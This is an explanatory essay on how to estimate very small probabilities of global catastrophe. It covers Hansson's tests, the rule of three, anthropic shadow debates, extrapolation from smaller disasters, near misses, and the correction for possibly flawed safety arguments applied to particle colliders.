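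5. Use "hypothetical retrospection" to find a course of action that will be defensible afterwards.

The fourth step doesn't mention asymmetry, presumably because the two tests already cover it. Polywater would fail at the second step, certainly by 1971 and arguably as soon as someone raised Hildebrand's objection.

The fifth step concerns what to do about a danger. In Hansson's *Hypothetical Retrospection* (2007), a person imagines that one of the possible futures has happened, looks back at the decision, and judges it by the values they hold now. Someone deciding whether to release the earthworm might imagine a future in which it has ruined soils everywhere, and another in which it was withheld and farmers have merely gone without better-aerated soil. Most people would find releasing the worm much harder to defend in the first future than withholding it in the second.

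### Objections to the method

Hansson designed his tests for cases in which nobody can estimate probabilities. Yet the critic has to judge that one effect is "not less plausible" than another, which sounds like a comparison of probabilities. Hansson anticipated this objection and explains that the condition holds either when the rival effect is at least as plausible or when nobody can tell which is more plausible. The condition is meant to stop people from arguing from bare possibilities when they have better information that points the other way.

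This is a good answer when such information exists. Without it, the critic lets two unknowns cancel out, which in practice is almost the same as giving them equal probabilities. The rule also makes it too easy to dismiss a danger through ignorance, because someone who has studied neither effect cannot tell them apart. The tests are therefore only as reliable as the scientific evaluation done before them.

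Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, calls arguments of this kind weak and preliminary, because more elaborate considerations will make them obsolete. He suggests they may serve as a heuristic for building better arguments. Hansson claimed little more for the tests, calling them a first beginning that would eliminate many untenable arguments and leave fewer for detailed analysis. The tests are enough for a first screening, as long as nobody treats a defeated argument as proof of safety.

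Hansson also concedes that his four criteria are informal. He thinks no exact mathematical method can solve the problem, and that the best anyone can hope for is a list that supports intuitive judgement. Two careful people could therefore fill in the table differently, especially in the last column, since Hansson allows that drastic economic reforms might count as interference with a complex system.

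Novelty has a different weakness as a criterion, because nearly every important technology is new when it arrives. It excludes bridges but few of the inventions anyone would want to screen. CFCs would have met all four criteria in 1930, when their chemical stability was part of their appeal, but so would an equally stable but harmless gas.

Hansson doesn't reply to this directly, but two of his examples reduce the problem. Sometimes a new technology repeats something that already happens in nature. Particles from space constantly hit the Earth with energies at least as high as those in particle accelerators, so an accelerator is less novel than it seems. Technologies also become less novel over time. In 1974 biologists suspended some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources, and resumed them with safeguards after a conference in February 1975.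 Hansson complains that some activists still describe genetic modification as a new technology with largely unknown effects.

A more radical objection is that any small change might have enormous consequences, so no option is safer than another. Hansson's example is a change to the liturgy of the Church of England that triggers an ecological disaster in Africa. He replies that planning would be pointless in such a world, and that experience gives us no reason to think we live in one, because ecosystems can withstand some kinds of disturbance and not others. This answers the liturgy example but is less reassuring about a new kind of disturbance, because our experience comes from disturbances that have already happened.

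### Dropped pencils and particle colliders

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue in *Probing the Improbable* that when experts give a disaster a tiny probability, the figure holds only if the experts' argument is sound, so some risk remains even if a report calls the disaster impossible. Some people raised a similar objection, that this reasoning seemed to prohibit everything, because nobody can completely rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world.

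Their main answer is that dropping a pencil has no plausible mechanism for destroying the world. *Not* dropping it therefore seems just as likely to destroy the world, and the expected losses balance. This argument adds probabilities to Hansson's test of alternative causes.

The two probabilities have to be almost exactly equal, however. With about eight billion people alive, a difference of one in a billion would amount to eight expected deaths, far too many to justify dropping a pencil. The answer works only because nobody has any reason to think that one choice is even slightly more dangerous than the other. Once somebody describes a credible mechanism, we have such a reason, even if the mechanism is improbable.

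In 2016 the poet and painter Peter Reynosa argued in the Huffington Post against the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, saying it might destroy the world through "unknown unknowns", dangers that nobody knows they are unaware of. Crease (2016), in *Unknown unknowns*, calls this a fallacy because it treats a lack of evidence as a reason to act. He points out that someone could invent a theory in which poetry and painting drive people to mass murder, but that banning poets and painters because of it would be insane.

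Crease is right about Reynosa's argument, which fails the test of alternative causes. Closing the collider could also have unknown consequences, for example if physicists then missed a discovery that humanity later needed. But Crease also claims that probabilities are a reliable guide only when they rest on sound principles and observed frequencies, and that acting on any others would be folly. By that standard, nobody should act on a warning about an event that has never happened, however good the reasons for the warning.

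Physicists had described specific ways a collider might cause a disaster. One was by creating "strange matter", which might convert ordinary matter on contact, much as Donahoe thought polywater would convert water. That fear is specific to high-energy collisions, so the answer about the pencil does not apply to it, and physicists had to reply with evidence. Hansson thinks the particles from space settle the question, while Ord and colleagues think the safety reports could still contain a mistake.

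Philosophers still disagree about how much evidence is needed before a described danger is worth taking seriously. In *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, Hopster (2021) treats this as a challenge for those who favour precaution, because they have to specify when the evidence is sufficient to make a harm a "real possibility", and critics doubt that they can. The answer may depend on what people propose to do about the danger. In the autumn of 1969, one unexplained spectrum was a good reason to analyse polywater carefully in sealed tubes, but not to ban its production.

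## What can the past say about events that have never happened?

When people ask how likely a credible danger is, a common answer is that it has never happened. That is real evidence, but its strength depends on how many chances the event has had to occur.

### The rule of three

Suppose an event has the same probability p in every trial, where a trial might be a flight or a year, and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without the event is (1 − p)^n. An upper bound is a value that the true probability is unlikely to exceed. To find one, look for the p at which a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

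(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so the bound is

p ≈ 3/n

The rule of three puts an upper bound of about 3/n on the risk of an event that has not happened in n trials. For an airline that has flown 3,000 times without a crash, the bound is about 1 in 1,000 per flight. This is usually called a 95% bound because, if the true risk were higher than 3/n, so long a clean record would occur less than 5% of the time. The probability that the risk is below 3/n also depends on what was known beforehand, so it may not be 95%.

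No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. By the rule of three, about 80 years without nuclear war gives a 95% upper bound of 3/80, or nearly 4%, on the annual risk. At that rate, a nuclear war within the next century would be about 98% likely. The record alone cannot distinguish that risk from one in a million a year. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take 3,000 years without nuclear war. The rule also assumes that the risk is the same every year, but it was probably higher in 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, than in 1995.

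If a technology has existed for ten years without disaster, the upper bound on its annual probability of disaster is about 26% (3/n is slightly too high when n is this small). For a technology that doesn't exist yet, n is zero and (1 − p)^0 equals 1 whatever p is, so every probability fits the record perfectly and there is no bound.

Counting smaller trials doesn't lower the bound on the global risk. If 300 laboratories work with an organism for ten years without a catastrophe, that makes 3,000 laboratory-years and an upper bound of 0.1% on the risk in each. But 300 laboratories run that risk every year, so the annual bound for the whole world is still near 30%.

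### How long humans have survived

For natural hazards the record is much longer. Beckstead and Ord point out that humans have existed for about 200,000 years, or 2,000 centuries. If the risk of natural extinction had been 1 in 500 per century, the chance of lasting this long would have been (1 − 1/500)^2,000, or about 1.8%. *Homo erectus*, which they call our closest ancestor, lasted about 18,000 centuries. If the risk had been 1 in 5,000 per century, the chance of that would have been (1 − 1/5,000)^18,000, or about 2.7%. Beckstead and Ord give both results as less than 2%, but the error in the second hardly affects their argument, because a risk of 1 in 4,600 would have given 2%.

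A bigger weakness is that *Homo erectus* lasted unusually long for a human species. *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) cites a median species lifespan of about 620,000 years for hominins (humans and their extinct relatives), or 970,000 after correcting for gaps in the fossil record.

In their own, more careful analysis, they assume a constant extinction rate μ, so the chance of surviving t years is e^(−μt), the continuous form of (1 − p)^n. They then compare each rate with a negligible one of 1 in 100 million a year. A rate fails their modest test if it makes the survival record ten times less likely than the negligible rate does, and their strict test if a million times less likely.

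| Survival record | Yearly risk is below (modest test) | Yearly risk is below (strict test) |
|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, 200,000 years | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, 315,000 years (older fossils from Morocco) | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
| The genus *Homo*, 2 million years | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

An upper bound of 1 in 14,000 a year is about 1 in 140 per century, which is higher than Beckstead and Ord's 1 in 500 but rests on a far stricter standard of evidence. The bound of 1 in 870,000 a year, or 1 in 8,700 per century, is lower than either of Beckstead and Ord's, but it requires treating earlier human species as a guide to our own. The fossil record is consistent with these bounds. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues count 18 mass extinctions in 541 million years, or about one every 30 million years.

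These bounds apply only to extinction. By one estimate, eruptions of more than 1,000 cubic kilometres have happened about every 17,000 years, so our species has probably lived through about a dozen. Researchers still dispute whether the largest eruption of the past two million years, 74,000 years ago, caused the human population to crash. A disaster that killed one person in eight could have happened many times in prehistory without ending the species or leaving a trace recognisable today.

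The bounds also don't apply to new technologies. They hold only for risks that have stayed the same or fallen since our ancestors' time, and nuclear weapons and engineered viruses did not exist 100,000 years ago. For a new hazard, we can count safe years only from when it first appeared. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give an example using Kennedy's odds that the Cuban missile crisis would lead to nuclear war. If even 0.1% of nuclear wars led to extinction, the risk of extinction in 1962 alone would have been more than four times their strict bound of 1 in 14,000.

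The bounds are somewhat useful for old hazards that modern life may have made worse. Someone who thinks a natural disease has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing extinction each year has to explain how air travel, crowding or something else has raised the risk at least 14-fold, or at least 870-fold under the tightest bound.

### Pasts that nobody could observe

An observation selection effect is a bias that arises because some events would have left nobody to observe them. *Evolutionary Catastrophes and the Goldilocks Problem* (2007) points out that a huge catastrophe could happen tomorrow, but that nobody can expect to find traces of one that would have prevented their own existence. In 2010 Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom called these unobservable histories the "anthropic shadow" and argued that it makes historical records understate the risk of very deadly events.

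Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, reconstructs the main example used to argue for an anthropic shadow. In each period, a planet has a 50% chance of a supervolcanic eruption, and life has a 10% chance of surviving one. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have no eruption in a single period. The other 500 would have one, and life would survive on 50 of them. Observers would therefore live on 550 planets, of which 50, or 1 in 11, have an eruption in their past. An observer who took 1 in 11 as the true rate would underestimate the chance of an eruption by a factor of 5.5.

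In *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (2005), the physicist Max Tegmark and Bostrom had already looked for a way around the problem. They wanted evidence that would look different if catastrophes were common, and that someone would still be alive to see. For some disasters, other planets provide it. Neither Mercury nor Neptune has turned into a black hole in 4.6 billion years, and life on Earth could have continued if either had.

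This doesn't work for vacuum decay, a hypothetical change in the state of empty space that would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Nobody could see it coming, so every observer sees an undamaged sky. Tegmark and Bostrom used the Earth's age instead:

1. They took an existing estimate of how many habitable planets formed at each time since the Big Bang.
2. If vacuum decay strikes any given place once every τ years on average, the share of places still intact after time t is e^(−t/τ). They multiplied the number of planets formed at each date by this share, which gives the formation dates that observers should expect to find.
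3. The smaller τ is, the more strongly this favours planets that formed early.
4. The Earth formed late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. If τ were 2.5 billion years, only 5% of observers would find so late a date, and if it were 1.1 billion, only 0.1% would.

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) concluded that natural catastrophes capable of destroying or permanently sterilizing a planet strike a given place at most about once in a billion years. They excluded disasters that depend on technology, such as nuclear war and engineered microbes, and extended the result to particle accelerators only because cosmic rays cause similar collisions in nature.

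The physicist Adrian Kent objected in *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* (Kent, 2005) that if disasters strike planets at a constant rate, a planet's chance of surviving its first few billion years is the same whenever it formed, so its formation date is no evidence about the rate. The date matters only if a catastrophe can ruin a region before a planet forms there. Kent is right about asteroids, which cannot do this, but vacuum decay would. In the extended version of their paper, Tegmark and Bostrom thank Kent for spotting loopholes in the first version and rely on the formation date only for vacuum decay.

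### The case against the anthropic shadow

Thomas, a philosopher at Oxford, thinks no correction was needed. He accepts the arithmetic of the 1,000 planets but says it is the wrong calculation, because it uses a known eruption rate to work out what survivors will find. Real observers have to estimate the rate from what they have found. They also know that life has lasted a long time, which would be surprising if deadly eruptions were common.

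To see how the two considerations combine, suppose observers find one eruption in 11 periods and want to compare a true rate of 1 in 2 with one of 1 in 11. As before, life has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption.

- Life would survive all 11 periods about 39% of the time at the low rate, but only 0.14% of the time at the high rate. Survival therefore favours the low rate by about 280 to 1.
- Among planets where life has survived, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as common at the high rate. This is the anthropic shadow, and it favours the high rate by about 4 to 1.

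Together they favour the low rate by about 72 to 1. The ratio would be the same if eruptions were harmless, because the 10% cancels out. Observers can therefore treat the record like a series of coin flips.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened here. Unlike a human, she could have discovered that life on Earth had ended. But she and a human have the same evidence about eruptions, so he argues that they should reach the same estimate. His argument depends on a disputed view about how people should use known chances when the number of observers depends on the outcome, and he expects critics to challenge that view.

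If Thomas is right, the simpler rule of three gives a tighter bound on vacuum decay than Tegmark and Bostrom's method. Applied to their figure of about 13.7 billion years for the age of the universe, it puts τ above roughly 4.5 billion years instead of 2.5 billion.

The dispute makes little difference to the bounds on human extinction. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tried to correct for the possibility that humans needed a long time to become capable of studying their own past. In their simplest model, the correction never loosened a bound by more than a factor of two. If the extinction rate had been very high, the few survivors would mostly have developed science early and found that their history was short. The bounds fail only if early science was almost impossible, which they consider implausible. Thomas thinks the original bounds needed no correction.

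At the threshold of a global catastrophe, observation selection can cause only a modest bias, even if Thomas is wrong, because a catastrophe that killed a billion people would leave about seven billion to record it. The short record is a much bigger problem. Some people apply the anthropic shadow to the Cold War and argue that surviving it is no evidence that the risk was low, because nobody would be here to discuss the alternative. *SSA rejects anthropic shadow, too*, an online essay on anthropic reasoning, rejects this argument. A simpler reply is that most nuclear wars would leave survivors.

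### From smaller disasters to larger ones

Smaller disasters of the same kind can make up for some of the missing data. Deaths in wars and terrorist attacks roughly follow a power law, in which the probability that an event kills more than x people is

P(deaths > x) = (m/x)^α

Here m is the smallest size the law covers, and α is an exponent that analysts estimate from past events. They usually plot size against probability on logarithmic scales, where a power law forms a straight line with a slope of −α. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, for example, fits such lines to yearly deaths from past epidemics.

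Under a power law with exponent α, disasters that kill more than a billion people are 1,000^α times less likely than those that kill more than a million. That is about 32 times less likely if α is 0.5, and 1,000 times if α is 1. If disasters with more than a million deaths happened every 25 years, those with more than a billion would happen about every 800 years in the first case and every 25,000 in the second. The exponent therefore makes a large difference, but estimates of it in the range of interest depend on a handful of very large events.

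Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, applied the method to biological attacks. They took an exponent of about 0.5 from earlier work on terrorism with chemical and biological weapons, so each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack about a third as likely. The share of attacks that kill more than five billion people is then (5 billion)^(−0.5), or about 1 in 70,000. They estimated a yearly extinction risk of 1.4 in a million, assuming that there is one attack a year and that a tenth of the attacks that large would eventually lead to extinction.

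The same calculation for war uses an exponent of 0.41, based on 97 wars between 1820 and 1997. It implies that about 1 war in 10,000 would kill more than five billion people. If a new war starts every two years, biological weapons account for a tenth of wars that large, and a tenth of those lead to extinction, the yearly risk of extinction from biological warfare is 0.5 in a million. The same exponent implies that about 1 war in 5,000, of any kind, would kill at least a billion people, which gives a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000.

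The formula behind the terrorism figure covers only attacks that kill at least one person, but the figure assumes one attack a year of any kind. Of the 42 bioterrorism incidents the paper cites from 1972 to 2014, only the American anthrax letters of 2001 killed anyone, causing five deaths. Counting only deadly attacks would cut the estimate about 40-fold. Raising the exponent from 0.5 to 0.6 would also make an attack with five billion deaths about nine times less likely. The exponent is based partly on chemical weapons, which do not spread from person to person.

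Millett and Snyder-Beattie call extrapolation from past attacks naive and warn that their estimates could be wrong by many orders of magnitude. They think the main future danger is technology that makes advanced biological weapons much easier to build, and past attacks can't reflect that change. Extrapolation also assumes that larger disasters are scaled-up versions of smaller ones. A contagious engineered virus causes harm in a different way from an anthrax letter, and nothing about anthrax letters determines how often attacks with such a virus will occur.

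Natural pandemics have a longer record, but Manheim (2018), in *Questioning estimates of natural pandemic risk*, argues that the probability of very large ones is more uncertain than that record suggests. He says that historical data contain selection biases and that the underlying risk changes over time, so the near absence of such pandemics is weaker evidence that they are rare than earlier analysts assumed. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, list some of the changes he has in mind: global travel, crowded megacities and factory farms that bring people closer to animals. Vaccines and better hospitals reduce the risk, so his argument justifies a wider range of estimates more clearly than it justifies higher estimates.

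The choice of curve is another source of error. Beard and colleagues note that one researcher assumed an exponential distribution for deaths from influenza pandemics. The probability of extreme events falls far faster under an exponential distribution than under a power law, even when both curves fit the smaller pandemics reasonably well. Beard and colleagues rate simple extrapolation low for rigour and consider it most useful as a starting point that better evidence can revise.

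### What near misses add

A record of disasters leaves out the occasions when one almost happened. Beard and colleagues give the example of asteroids of a certain size, which have a 0.004 probability of hitting the Earth in any year. A century of records would probably contain no impacts but might contain many close passes. Suppose astronomers had seen 40 of these asteroids pass within ten Earth radii of the planet's centre in that century. The Earth fills a hundredth of a circle that size, so, ignoring gravity, 40 passes suggest 0.4 impacts per century, or 0.004 a year.

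Few hazards have such simple geometry. Woo (2018) proposes a more general method in *Counterfactual Disaster Risk Analysis*. Analysts take a past event, ask what small change would have turned it into a disaster, and estimate how likely that change was. They then multiply that likelihood by the yearly frequency of such events to get the yearly probability of disaster.

Woo applies this to the Soufrière Hills volcano on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. A standard catalogue published shortly before the volcano erupted in 1995 listed only one earlier eruption, in 1630. It omitted three periods of unrest, in the 1890s, 1930s and 1960s, which may have been failed eruptions. Counting these episodes, Woo puts the yearly probability of an eruption at about 1%, compared with roughly 0.3% from one eruption in 365 years. Further eruptions destroyed the island's capital, Plymouth, in 1997.

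Woo made this estimate after the disaster, when it was easier to see which signs mattered. At 1% a year, the chance of 365 quiet years would have been only 3%, so either his figure is somewhat high or the volcano had become more active. The unrest was still a good reason to be more concerned than the catalogue suggested.

Hurricane Ivan is a better test because the estimate came before the disaster. In September 2004 the storm was heading for New Orleans, and forecasters at one stage gave it a 25% chance of striking the city as an extreme storm. It turned away, but Hurricane Katrina flooded the city less than a year later. Woo argues that no statistical treatment of earlier wind speeds could have warned of Katrina's losses, but that a study of what Ivan might have done would have been more useful.

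The same calculation is possible for nuclear war. If the Cuban missile crisis was the only near miss in 80 years, and Kennedy's odds of between one in three and even were right, the yearly probability is about 0.4% to 0.6%. That is well below the 4% bound, but it still implies a chance of between a third and a half over a century. Counting other crises would raise the estimate. But Kennedy's odds were his personal judgment, and a historian who thought both leaders would always have backed down could reach a much lower figure from the same events.

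Woo and Johnson's *Stochastic Modeling of Possible Pasts to Illuminate Future Risk* extends the method to disease. It describes a worse version of Middle East Respiratory Syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease, and argues that attention to this scenario in 2015 would have prepared the world better for COVID-19. But analysts can imagine a worse version of almost any event, and unless they can defend a probability for the change that makes it worse, they show only that it is possible. Woo told Temblor, in *To find a Black Swan event, think about the unthinkable*, that the method doesn't reveal when something will happen, and that "you just know that something is a possibility".

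There have been no near misses with an organism that nobody has made. Analysts can use accidents with existing organisms, such as laboratory infections, as the closest substitute, but these help estimate the likelihood of only one step in the chain of events leading to a catastrophe.

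## How far can a very small calculated probability be trusted?

When there are no disasters or near misses to count, scientists can sometimes calculate a probability from theory and related observations. The result may be as small as one in a billion, but scientific arguments are flawed far more often than that. Ord and colleagues worked out how much this should change the estimate.

### The chance that the argument is wrong

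Call the catastrophe X, and let A mean that the scientists' argument is sound. Their calculation gives P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. This is a conditional estimate. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs P(X), the probability of catastrophe when the scientists may have made a mistake:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a safety report puts the probability of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its argument looks very solid, so a reader gives it only a one in a thousand chance of being flawed. The reader also thinks that catastrophe would be very unlikely even then, and puts that probability at one in a thousand too. The two terms are:

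- argument sound: 0.000000001 × 0.999, or about one in a billion;
- argument flawed: 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million.

The total is just over one in a million, a thousand times the reported figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so the total would hardly change even if the scientists had reported one in a trillion or called the catastrophe impossible.

The correction matters only when the reported probability is very small and the stakes are very high. Adding 0.001 percentage points for possible error doubles a reported risk of 0.001%, but raises a reported risk of 10% only to 10.001%. An extra one in a million chance is negligible for a house fire, but for an event that would kill a billion people it adds 1,000 expected deaths.

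### Errors of theory, model and calculation

To estimate P(A), Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. An astronomer who wants to know whether an asteroid will hit the Earth takes a theory of gravity, builds a model by choosing which bodies to include and measuring their positions and speeds, and then does the sums. If T, M and C mean that the theory, the model and the calculations are good enough for the question, then

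P(A) = P(T) × P(M|T) × P(C)

If the theory, model and calculation each have a 99.9% chance of being good enough, the argument as a whole has about a 0.3% chance of being flawed. This assumes that a calculation error is equally likely whether or not the theory and model are right.

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth is their example of a theory that failed. In the nineteenth century Kelvin calculated from the planet's temperature and the rate at which heat passes through rock that it was 20 to 40 million years old. The true figure is about 4.5 billion. Nobody then knew about radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from within, so no amount of checking would have revealed the omission. (Kelvin's model was also at fault. In 1895 his former assistant John Perry objected that movement of material inside the Earth would make the estimate far too low.)

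The Castle Bravo test of 1 March 1954 shows how a model can fail even when the theory is sound. American physicists expected the hydrogen bomb to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15. Fallout reached inhabited parts of the Marshall Islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. According to Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung*, a report on a 2008 conference where Ord presented the argument, the designers had overlooked that fast neutrons split lithium-7, producing tritium, which fuels the explosion. The designers were leading experts in a hard science, and they knew the stakes were high.

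Calculation errors are the easiest to count. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones. Researchers have found that hospital staff get the dose wrong about 1% to 2% of the time when giving drugs, even though a patient's life may depend on it. Ord and colleagues assume that risk analysts are more careful, and suggest a one in a thousand chance of error per simple calculation. They also cite a study of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found mistakes in about 11% of the statistical results, largely from rounding and copying.

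Ord and colleagues use retractions, the formal withdrawal of published papers, to estimate how often whole arguments are seriously flawed. Journals had retracted about 6 in every 100,000 biomedical papers, but a 2007 analysis estimated that the figure would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. Ord and colleagues treat this estimate as a minimum for serious flaws, since many flawed papers are never retracted.

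The studies behind these rates date from 2004 to 2008. Journals have retracted many more papers since then, but fraud and businesses that sell fake papers account for much of the increase, so newer totals are a poor guide to how often careful physicists make honest mistakes. The older rates come mainly from medicine and biology, so they have a similar problem. They support one in a thousand as a rough starting point for the chance of a serious flaw in a safety report, but not as a measured rate.

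### What people feared from particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their method on two machines that smash particles together at nearly the speed of light. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) near New York began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, started up in 2008. Critics mainly feared that a collision might trigger vacuum decay, create strange matter, or make a black hole that swallowed the Earth.

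Ordinary matter contains two kinds of quark, up and down. Strange matter would also contain a third, and some physicists have suggested that it might be more stable than ordinary matter. A small lump of it, called a strangelet, would attract atomic nuclei if it had a negative charge. It might then absorb them and grow until it had converted the whole planet into strange matter. A positively charged strangelet would repel nuclei and do no harm, and theory suggests that any stable strangelet would be positive.

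Physicists' main answer to all three fears is that such collisions already happen naturally. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, strike the Earth and other bodies with energies higher than any collider can reach. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) multiplied the rate at which sufficiently energetic cosmic rays arrive by the Earth's surface area and age, and got more than 3 × 10^22 collisions at or above the LHC's energy. Each of the LHC's two largest detectors was due to record about 10^17. The equivalent of the whole LHC programme has therefore already happened about 100,000 times on the Earth and about 10^31 times across the visible universe.

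The physicists recognised a weakness in this comparison. In a collider, two beams meet head-on, so anything they create may be almost at rest. A cosmic ray hits a stationary target, so whatever it creates flies onward at great speed. A fast strangelet would probably break up before it could absorb anything, and a fast, uncharged black hole might pass straight through the Earth. The survival of the Earth or the Moon is therefore weaker evidence than it would seem from the number of collisions.

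### The strangelet estimate for RHIC

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, got round this problem by considering collisions between two cosmic rays in space. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Heavy cosmic rays of nearly equal energy occasionally meet almost head-on. Any strangelet they made would be slow, as in a collider.
2. Slow strangelets would come to rest in the gas between the stars, and some of that gas would later form new stars.
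3. A strangelet inside a star would consume it and release even more energy than a supernova, the explosion of a dying star.
4. A typical galaxy has about five supernovae per thousand years. Astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had added half as many again.
5. The chance of a dangerous strangelet is therefore below 1 in 10^19 per collision. At 20 billion collisions a year, the risk from RHIC is below 2 in a billion a year.

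Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the full derivation. If each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, more than a million times the yearly bound.

Some mistakes would not matter, because Dar and colleagues made pessimistic assumptions throughout. For example, they counted only collisions between nuclei as heavy as lead. If collisions between iron nuclei produced strangelets just as readily, their safety margin would be about 100 billion times larger, and a factor-of-two error would be negligible. But pessimistic values cannot correct a model that omits something important, as the Castle Bravo designers' model did.

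In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that such arguments had ignored observation selection effects, since nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. Ord and colleagues present this as a demonstrated flaw in an important safety argument. If Thomas is right that no correction for the anthropic shadow is needed, it was not a flaw. Tegmark and Bostrom's own calculation gave a lower risk, of less than one in a trillion a year. The case is some evidence that experts overlook things, but the alleged flaw revealed no danger.

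In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2003), Adrian Kent found clearer mistakes in how the physicists interpreted their results. Dar and colleagues wrote that RHIC could safely run for 500 million years, but Kent noted that their result was an upper bound on the risk. If the true risk were that high, running RHIC for 500 million years would have about a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. For the planned ten years, the bound was 2 in 100 million, which Kent multiplied by a world population of six billion to get 120 expected deaths. He doubted that the government would have approved an experiment certain to kill 120 people.

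The official review for RHIC's laboratory, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, concluded that physical laws "firmly excluded" the feared mechanisms. According to Kent, the first version also said that an upper bound of about 1 in 10,000 on the probability of destroying the Earth left a comfortable margin of error. The reviewers removed that statement after he objected, and said they were not trying to decide what risk was acceptable. In 2015, Kent corrected his own paper, which had misstated one of the reviewers' bounds by a factor of two, but the error did not affect his conclusion.

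### The layered argument about black holes

In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, the legal scholar Johnson (2017) describes how the safety case for black holes at particle colliders changed several times. In 1999 physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. In 2001 two teams showed that the Large Hadron Collider might, if space has extra dimensions. A CERN group answered in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate almost at once through Hawking radiation, a process that Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. In 2004 a leading physicist questioned the theory.

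CERN then commissioned new work, which led to a long paper by Giddings and Mangano (2008), *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Johnson writes that CERN had stopped relying on Hawking radiation, but Giddings and Mangano kept it as their first line of defence and added others in case it failed:

- **Decay.** Hawking radiation follows from several different lines of theory. More generally, quantum mechanics implies that if particles can combine to make a tiny black hole, it can decay back into such particles, probably within about 10^-27 seconds.
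- **Charge.** If the black holes were stable, most would start with an electric charge. The Earth and the Sun would have stopped the charged ones that cosmic rays made, and both bodies still exist. To be dangerous, black holes would have to lose their charge without decaying, although physicists expect both processes to depend on similar quantum effects.
- **Growth.** If they were stable and neutral, their growth would depend on the distance at which gravity starts to behave in the ordinary way. If this is less than about 20 nanometres, a black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining lifetime to consume the Earth.
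- **Dense stars.** If the distance is greater than about 1.5 nanometres, cosmic rays would have made black holes that destroyed white dwarfs, the dense remnants of dead stars. Astronomers see white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

The last two ranges overlap, so together they cover every distance. Giddings and Mangano also assumed the fastest plausible growth inside the Earth and the slowest inside a star, so that their errors would tend to exaggerate the danger.

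Ord and colleagues praise this structure because each layer covers some of the cases in which the one before it fails. If three arguments each had a 1% chance of failing, and their failures were independent, all three would fail only one time in a million. But if they all depended on the same assumption, and it had a 0.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of all three failing would be at least one in a thousand. The first two layers share assumptions about quantum mechanics. The argument from dense stars is more independent, since it depends mostly on how gravity and matter behave at larger distances, where physicists have tested both.

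### A limit for the Large Hadron Collider

Giddings and Mangano didn't give a probability of disaster. Ord and colleagues therefore worked backwards from the number of expected deaths that people might accept. They took 1,000 as an illustration, with a world population of 6.5 billion:

1. 6.5 billion × P(X) must be no more than 1,000, so P(X) must be no more than about 1.5 in 10 million.
2. P(X) is at least as large as the part that comes from a flawed argument, P(X|not A) × P(not A), so this part must also be below 1.5 in 10 million.
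3. Suppose the safety argument has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. Then P(X|not A) must be below 0.00000015 ÷ 0.0001, or 0.15%.

They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument for it, and concluded that the safety report should not be the final word. A limit of 1,000 deaths was also generous. Kent guessed that most people would accept fewer than about ten certain deaths for a collider experiment, and a limit of ten would lower the 0.15% to 0.0015%.

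The result depends heavily on P(X|not A), as these invented combinations show:

| Chance that the argument is flawed | Chance of disaster if it is | Resulting chance of disaster | Expected deaths, out of 6.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 6,500 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.15% | 1.5 in 10 million | about 1,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million | 1 in 10 billion | 0.65 |
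| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a trillion | 0.0065 |

At the 2008 conference, Ord put the overall chance of disaster from the LHC at between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, according to a correction in Reason. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, his range implies a 0.1% to 10% chance of disaster given a flaw. The LHC has since run for years without a disaster, but this hardly tests his estimate, because even a 1 in 10,000 risk left a 99.99% chance of survival.

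### Objections and replies

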